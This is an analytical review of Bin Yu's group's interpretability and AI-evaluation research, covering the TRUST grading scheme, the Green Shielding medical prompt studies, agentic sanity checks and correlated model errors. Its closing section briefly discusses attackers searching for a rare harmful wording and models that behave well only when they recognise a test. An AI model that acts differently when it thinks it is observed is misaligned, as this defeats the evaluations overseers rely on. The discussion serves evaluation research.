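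The reported p-values are very small, but they come from measuring large numbers of cells from two cell lines, so they give little idea of how the effect varies between people. The genetic data came only from White British participants, and the team could not repeat the analysis elsewhere because no other large database combined heart scans with genetic data. The team also made no comparison with gene pairs from the middle of the ranking, so it is unclear how often a pair that lo-siRF had not recommended would have passed the same test. Still, none of the variants linked to *IGF1R* had reached significance in the standard genetic tests, so the team would probably not have chosen this experiment without lo-siRF.

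### The five tiers of TRUST

In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) turned this experience into a grading scheme called TRUST. They argue that researchers too often defend an interpretation method with a few good examples. TRUST grades the method as a whole, and each higher tier requires stronger outside evidence.

1. **Task-aligned PDR foundations.** The method passes the three PDR tests for a stated task and audience. Average accuracy is not enough, and evaluators should also look at important subgroups and the worst errors.
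2. **Rigorous epistemic grounding.** Independent experts review the explanations, ideally without knowing which are real and which are controls. The explanations have to come in a form that experts can check without spending unrealistic amounts of time.
3. **Unifying semantic understanding.** Similar cases get similar explanations, and people from different fields understand them in the same way. To a statistician "bias" may mean a systematic error, while a regulator may take it to mean discrimination.
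4. **Scope transferability.** The method works on at least dozens of varied tasks, including some where researchers already know the right answer.
5. **Targeted prospective validation.** An explanation leads to a new experiment or intervention, and the result confirms it.

One purpose of explaining a model is contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge a system's decision. Sanchez and Yu mention nH Predict, an algorithm used by the insurer UnitedHealth, which Congress has investigated over denials of care. A patient challenging such a decision needs to know what it was based on, and a misleading explanation could lead the patient to dispute the wrong reason. Sanchez and Yu want people to be able to challenge a system's design and the values built into it as well as its individual outputs.

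### How the language-model methods fare

Sanchez and Yu grade iRF and three methods that involve language models.

| Method | What it explains | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRF | Random forests trained on biological data | Robust | Partial | Robust | Partial | Robust |
| CD-T | A language model that reads pathology reports | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed |
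| SPEX | Language models that answer questions | Partial | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial | Unaddressed |
| GCT | Models of brain activity | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Robust |

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) looks for groups of words that affect a model's answer together. Suppose someone asks where the director of a film was born and supplies two documents, one naming the director and the other giving the birthplace. The model needs both facts, so a method that scores each word separately could miss the connection. SPEX hides different parts of the text and records how the output changes. Because 20 phrases can be hidden in more than a million combinations, SPEX assumes that only a few combinations matter and finds them from far fewer trials using a mathematical shortcut called a sparse Fourier transform. A later version, ProxySPEX, trains a model that takes less compute to run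 to imitate the language model's responses, and needs only about a tenth as many calls to the language model itself.

On questions that require facts from several documents, SPEX's explanations were 20% more faithful to the model than those from methods that score words separately. However, people had marked the relevant facts only as a list of words, so comparing SPEX's results with those facts could not show whether it had found the right combinations. No one used the explanations to improve the model's reasoning.

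CD-T (Contextual Decomposition for Transformers) traces which internal parts of a language model contribute to its output. Yu's group applied it to a model that assigned prostate cancer scores from pathology reports, a version of the early and fairly small language model BERT. Urologists found the words it highlighted relevant to diagnosis, and the highlights helped them tell better models from worse ones. Sanchez and Yu rate CD-T lower because it gives a path through the model's components rather than a clinical reason, and nobody has shown that doctors can reliably translate one into the other.

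GCT (Generative Causal Testing) gets the top grade in Tier 5, but it tests claims about the brain, not about why a language model gave a particular answer. It starts with a model that uses a language model's internal representations to predict how a small region of a person's brain will respond to text. GCT finds the phrases with the strongest predicted response, and another language model summarises what they have in common, such as body parts. A language model then writes a story on that theme, and researchers use a brain scan to check whether the region responds to it. CD-T and SPEX, the two methods that do explain language models' answers, have no Tier 5 evidence.

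### How much weight should the grades carry?

Sanchez and Yu acknowledge that iRF inspired the scheme, so iRF's high grades are not an independent test of either the method or the scheme. Yu also co-wrote the original papers on all four methods. To their credit, they give the group's language-model methods rather poor grades. But they don't grade any methods from outside the group. They also set no clear threshold between "partial" and "robust", so another evaluator could easily reach different results.

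Some of iRF's grades look generous. Tier 5 requires a new experiment, yet Sanchez and Yu count the fruit-fly pairs already in the literature as part of the evidence. They also say that experiments confirmed four of the five suggestions from the heart study. These five were presumably the three single genes and two pairs that the team silenced. If so, the 80% success rate includes *TTN* and *IGF1R*, which Tang describes in the slides as already well known to affect cell size. The slides also list a third recommended pair, *CCDC141* with *TNKS*, which the team did not silence.

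In Tier 3, Sanchez and Yu criticise CD-T for lacking evidence that doctors understand it consistently. They give iRF the top grade because its rules use familiar variables and simple logic, but they cite no test of whether biologists interpret those rules consistently. None of the case studies tests contestability directly, for instance by checking whether an explanation helps patients challenge a mistake.

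I would therefore treat TRUST as a useful checklist and put little weight on the grades.

 It asks for the right kinds of evidence, especially new experiments, whoever does the grading.

### From genes to language models

Success with genes may not carry over to language models. In the heart study, each feature was a known genetic variant, and the team could measure cell size. The parts of a language model have no agreed meaning in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one represents before they can test what it does.

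*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult to know whether an explanation of a model is correct. Imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A unit inside the model that responds to male doctors could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no one can tell which from the training data. If it represents "doctor", the model may be choosing a gender based on a profession, which would be a bias, but there may be no bias if it represents "male".

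Real models have similar problems. Lee and colleagues describe researchers who used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find a feature linked to refusing requests. The feature, found in chat conversations, did not generalise to ordinary web text. Tiers 3 and 4 should catch this kind of instability. Lee and colleagues reach a similar standard independently of TRUST. They argue that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour.

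Language models are much easier to experiment on than cells. Researchers can change a model's internal activity and rerun it in seconds, whereas silencing genes in heart cells takes a laboratory. A lack of Tier 5 evidence is therefore harder to excuse for a language-model method than for a genetic one.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards practical tests of this sort. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts less emphasis on fully explaining neural networks and more on monitoring models for misbehaviour and investigating its causes. Researchers can test this work on real incidents even without a complete explanation of the model.

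## What does this work contribute to AI safety?

Yu's work on AI risk starts with the decisions of the people who build and use a model, whereas monitoring of that kind looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. In her abstract for a November 2026 lecture, in Florida State University's *Myles Hollander Distinguished Lectureship 2026*, she writes that judgment calls create hidden uncertainties that "drive many of the risks associated with AI". Henry (2026), in *Milne Lecture 2026*, used the same claim to announce Yu's May lecture at Oregon State University. Yu (2023), in *Veridical Data Science Toward Trustworthy AI*, had already called such choices "often responsible" for the dangers of AI.

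Yu's claim is easy to believe for medical software. In *Interview, Building trust in medical AI algorithms with veridical data science* (Behr, 2023), she described an earlier class in which three teams of students cleaned the same head-injury data. One team discarded 23% of the records and got the best results on the rest, but Yu thought a real clinic would be very unlikely to see results that good. Her claim fits fraud and cyberattacks less well, where the harm comes from someone using a system that works as intended. She does not say in the abstracts which risks she means.

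Yu is more definite about regulation, at least in medicine. She told Behr that medical AI needs "a lot more vetting and regulations", and that PCS documentation should invite oversight from regulators, doctors and patients. She also said the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved some treatments that it should not have, because the analysis of their trials understated the uncertainty. She takes no position on catastrophic risk in the interview or the lecture abstracts.

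Yu also uses "alignment" differently from most AI safety researchers, who usually mean that an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended. In the abstract of a UC Irvine lecture, Yu (2025) says that medical staff, patients, administrators, public health officials and taxpayers all help to define alignment in healthcare.

### Two kinds of AI safety

*Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), which Yu co-wrote, divides AI safety into two parts. "AI Safety I" is work on catastrophic and worst-case risks. Much of it consists of red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find how it can fail. "AI Safety II" covers routine risks to ordinary users, such as a model giving a frightened patient and a calm one different answers about the same symptoms. Sanchez and Yu give examples of harm from everyday use, including lawyers who unknowingly cited invented court cases and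 teachers who wrongly accused non-native speakers of misconduct.

Li and colleagues argue that red-teaming gives most people who use AI little guidance, because they are not attacking it. This is a good reason to study ordinary use, but separating it from attacks confuses how severe a harm is with whether anyone intends it. An AI agent might do serious damage while carrying out an innocent request, and that risk does not fit clearly into either category.

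Green Shielding is their research programme for AI Safety II. It treats a model as a finished product and aims to produce something like an instruction manual for it. University researchers can rarely retrain the largest models, but they can measure how the models' answers change when users phrase things differently.

Li and colleagues set out three criteria for such studies, which they call CUE. The tasks should come from real use (context), the scores should reflect what matters for the task (utility), and the researchers should vary the wording as real users do (elicitation). The first two correspond roughly to predictability in PCS, and the third to stability.

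### The pilot on exam questions

The researchers began with 949 questions from MedQA and 921 from MedXpertQA, two sets of medical exam questions. They removed the multiple-choice options and gave the questions to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It answered 59.9% of the MedQA questions correctly and 19.3% of the harder MedXpertQA ones.

They then changed one feature of the prompt at a time. Adding a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer should not be acute myelogenous leukemia", cut accuracy on MedQA to 49.2%. Removing the patient's symptom history cut it to 38.0%, which is less surprising because the model had less information. Putting the answer options back raised accuracy to 82.1%, so a multiple-choice score can greatly overstate how well a model would answer a patient who doesn't give it a list of options.

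Changes of tone hardly affected average accuracy. When Li and colleagues added a sentence about the patient's anxiety, accuracy on MedQA was 58.7%, even though 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. They count these changes as sensitivity to tone. However, they ran the model at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run, so some or all of the changes could be due to chance. They don't report how often answers changed when the prompt stayed the same.

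### What happened with real patients' questions

Exam questions contain all the necessary facts and have one right answer, which is rarely true of a patient's message. The main experiment therefore used questions patients had sent to doctors on an online consultation service. A language model searched the first 20,000 exchanges in a public collection and picked out 2,697 in which the patient explicitly asked for a diagnosis or cause.

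These questions had no answer key, so the researchers made one using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, three of the strongest models of the time. Another model first reduced each message to the patient's details, symptoms and test results. Each of the three then listed the plausible diagnoses and marked which were highly likely and which were dangerous enough that a doctor should consider ruling them out. A diagnosis entered the answer key if at least two of the three agreed.

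Two kinds of score compare a model's answer with this key:

- **Plausibility** is the number of diagnoses in the answer that match the plausible list, divided by the number of diagnoses in the answer.
- **Coverage** is the number of likely diagnoses in the key that the answer mentions, divided by the number of likely diagnoses in the key. The researchers calculate it separately for dangerous diagnoses. It is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction interval.

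If a model suggests four conditions for a patient with chest pain and three are on the plausible list, its plausibility is 75%. If the key contains two dangerous conditions and the model mentions one, its coverage of dangerous diagnoses is 50%. A model can usually raise its coverage by listing more conditions, but it risks adding implausible ones.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite each message as a short, third-person clinical summary. It removed emotional language and irrelevant details but kept the medical facts, including any diagnosis the patient had suggested. Another model checked that no facts had been lost or added. The researchers compared five models' answers to the original and rewritten messages, and scored the replies doctors gave on the service.

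| | GPT-5-mini, original | GPT-5-mini, rewritten | GPT-4.1-mini, original | GPT-4.1-mini, rewritten | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 78.1% | 87.9% | 84.4% | 86.6% | 83.4% |
| Coverage of likely diagnoses | 74.3% | 50.8% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 41.3% |
| Coverage of dangerous diagnoses | 44.3% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Diagnoses per answer | 7.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
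| Answers that admit uncertainty | 94.6% | 22.5% | 63.9% | 14.6% | 45.3% |

All five models changed in the same direction, but GPT-5-mini changed far more than the rest. Its coverage of dangerous diagnoses fell by 19 percentage points, while the other four fell by 2.5 to about 7 points. Its lists had also been by far the longest at the start, so there was more to drop from them.

After rewriting, every model was much less likely to say that it lacked the information to make a diagnosis, and the models made more claims about the patient that the message did not support. Li and colleagues therefore seem wrong to describe the models' behaviour after rewriting as "more cautious". For someone deciding whether to see a doctor, these changes may matter more than the length of the list.

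The physicians' low scores do not show that they were worse at diagnosis. They were replying to a patient and usually named the one or two conditions they thought most likely, so a doctor who had silently ruled out a heart attack would get no credit for it.

### How good was the answer key?

Two clinicians independently checked the answer key for 50 of the questions. They agreed that the key wrongly included a dangerous diagnosis in only one question, but that it omitted at least one dangerous diagnosis in 10. In 28 questions, at least one clinician thought a dangerous diagnosis was missing.

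The clinicians rarely agreed on what was missing, though. They both added the same dangerous diagnosis only once across all 50 questions. Li and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to vague messages, which is plausible, since a patient who mentions only a stomach ache could have dozens of conditions. The key is probably good enough for comparing two versions of the same message, because any gaps affect both scores. The absolute figures are less reliable, so a coverage of 25% does not mean a model missed three-quarters of the dangerous conditions a careful doctor would have considered.

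### Was it the tone or the question?

The rewriting also changed the patient's question. The instructions, which Li and colleagues print in an appendix, require every rewritten message to end with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" and forbid asking for a list of possibilities. A patient's own message might have asked what could be causing the pain and whether it was serious. Asking for the single most likely diagnosis should produce a shorter list, which will tend to have higher plausibility and lower coverage. The new question could therefore explain much of the result even if tone had no effect.

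Li and colleagues also tested standardising only some features of the messages. Removing the patients' guesses and irrelevant details made little difference. Standardising the format or the tone had a larger effect, and standardising both had a larger effect still. The format test is inconclusive because tidying up a messy request also changes the question. The tone test could be conclusive if it kept the patient's own question, but the researchers print only the instructions for the full rewrite, so readers cannot check whether it did.

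Another of their experiments suggests that direct requests have a strong effect. When they told GPT-4.1-mini to consider dangerous conditions, the number of diagnoses in its answers to the rewritten messages rose from 3.8 to 8.4. It also covered more of the dangerous conditions, but the researchers thought such long lists much less useful. A simple test could separate the two explanations by keeping each patient's message intact and changing only the final question.

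Until someone does this, the experiment shows that a realistic rewrite can change a medical answer considerably, but not that a calm tone makes a model overlook dangerous conditions. The practical lesson may be that patients who want to know about dangerous possibilities should ask about them, which is simpler than what the paper implies.

### Evidence from a newer model

Four of the five models in the study were smaller, cheaper versions of their companies' models. The researchers did not test the three stronger models that wrote the answer key, so the size of the effect on the best current models is unknown.

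Yu's group has tested a stronger system on a different task. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running GPT-5.2-Codex to analyse 11 datasets. For each dataset, the agent answered a yes-or-no research question with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers varied details that should not matter to a competent analyst, such as the column names or an opening remark that the user expected a yes. They ran the agent 100 times on each dataset, then another 100 times after shuffling every column, which destroys any real relationship in the data.

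A positive conclusion had to pass two checks. The average score on the real data had to be clearly above 50, and the scores on the real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 20%. Five datasets passed both checks. The researchers report that positive conclusions were not well supported in the other six.

The problem is less serious than that figure suggests, because in five of the six, the agent's average answer was on the "no" side. The main risk was that a user would run it once and happen to get a yes. The agent failed most clearly on a dataset about schools, where the average was 55.8 but the scores overlapped by 28% with those from shuffled data.

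Rewolinski and colleagues also report that the scores were distributed in much the same way whichever detail they changed. This suggests that an opening remark about the expected answer did not sway the agent much, unlike the mistaken beliefs that swayed GPT-4.1-mini in the medical pilot. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models share all the weaknesses of older ones. However, the agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

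The shuffled data make this a better test than rewording alone. Rewolinski and colleagues call consistency "necessary but not sufficient", because an agent might say yes whatever the data contain. Shuffling exposes that fault, but it would not expose an agent that mistakes a correlation for a cause, because it removes the correlation too. As agents take on more scientific work, an easy check for invented findings could be one of PCS's more useful contributions to AI safety.

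### Advice for hospitals and chatbot users

*Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (Alaa and Yu, 2024) applies PCS to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others adapt to particular tasks. A hospital that uses one usually cannot see which data the developer chose or how the developer cleaned the data. Its staff then make further judgment calls when they write prompts or train the model on the hospital's records.

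Alaa and Yu want developers to disclose their data, algorithms and criteria for release, much as drug companies make disclosures to the FDA. They recommend testing models on difficult medical cases, having outside researchers red-team them before release, and monitoring them afterwards. They also want hospitals to report how much their results depend on the prompt. They would assume that a model does not improve patients' outcomes or inform clinical decisions until a test shows otherwise.

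This is sensible advice, but the paper is a short proposal with no experiments. Alaa and Yu's most distinctive request, and the hardest to meet, is that developers vary each judgment call and record the effect, as far as their computing resources allow. Few would have the resources to do this for a large model, so most stability checks will be limited to what people can change easily, such as the prompt or the choice of model.

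Rewolinski and Yu give data analysts similar advice for using chatbots. They suggest rewording a question to see whether the answer changes, asking several systems the same question, and checking the answer against a reliable outside source. *Probing the Stochastic Machine* (2026), a paper on teaching statistics, also treats changing the prompt or the model as a stability check.

Rewolinski and Yu compare this approach to combining the opinions of good doctors. The comparison works best if the advisers make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree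 a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

When a user asks two such models the same question, disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Out of 100 questions that both models got wrong, they would disagree on about 40 and give the same wrong answer on the other 60, which the user could mistake for confirmation. Shared errors may also affect the Green Shielding answer key, which omitted a diagnosis only when at least two of the three models had left it out. Both clinicians found dangerous omissions in a fifth of the questions they checked, though this evidence is weaker because they seldom named the same omission.

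Checking an outside source is therefore the most valuable of the three suggestions, though it also takes the most work. Rewording the question is the least informative when the answer stays the same, because a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it in response to both wordings.

### Hostile users and models that recognise tests

Good results on patients' questions are little evidence that a model can resist misuse, because tests of ordinary use can miss the rare failures that an attacker looks for. If one wording in 100,000 got a model to give dangerous instructions, a study that ran 2,697 messages five times each would probably not find one, but an attacker could try variations until one worked.

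A model might also behave well only when it detects signs of a test. Rewording the prompts would not reveal this if every version still looked like a test. Green Shielding may help a little because it uses real messages, which look more like ordinary use than exam questions do. Li and colleagues did not investigate this. They studied models that answered single messages without taking any actions, but they suggest extending the work to longer conversations and to agents, where a small difference in wording could lead to a different series of actions.

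Li and colleagues present Green Shielding as a complement to red-teaming. That is a fair reply to the point about hostile users, since red-teamers already study them. It is a weaker reply to the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested, because a model might recognise red-teaming too.
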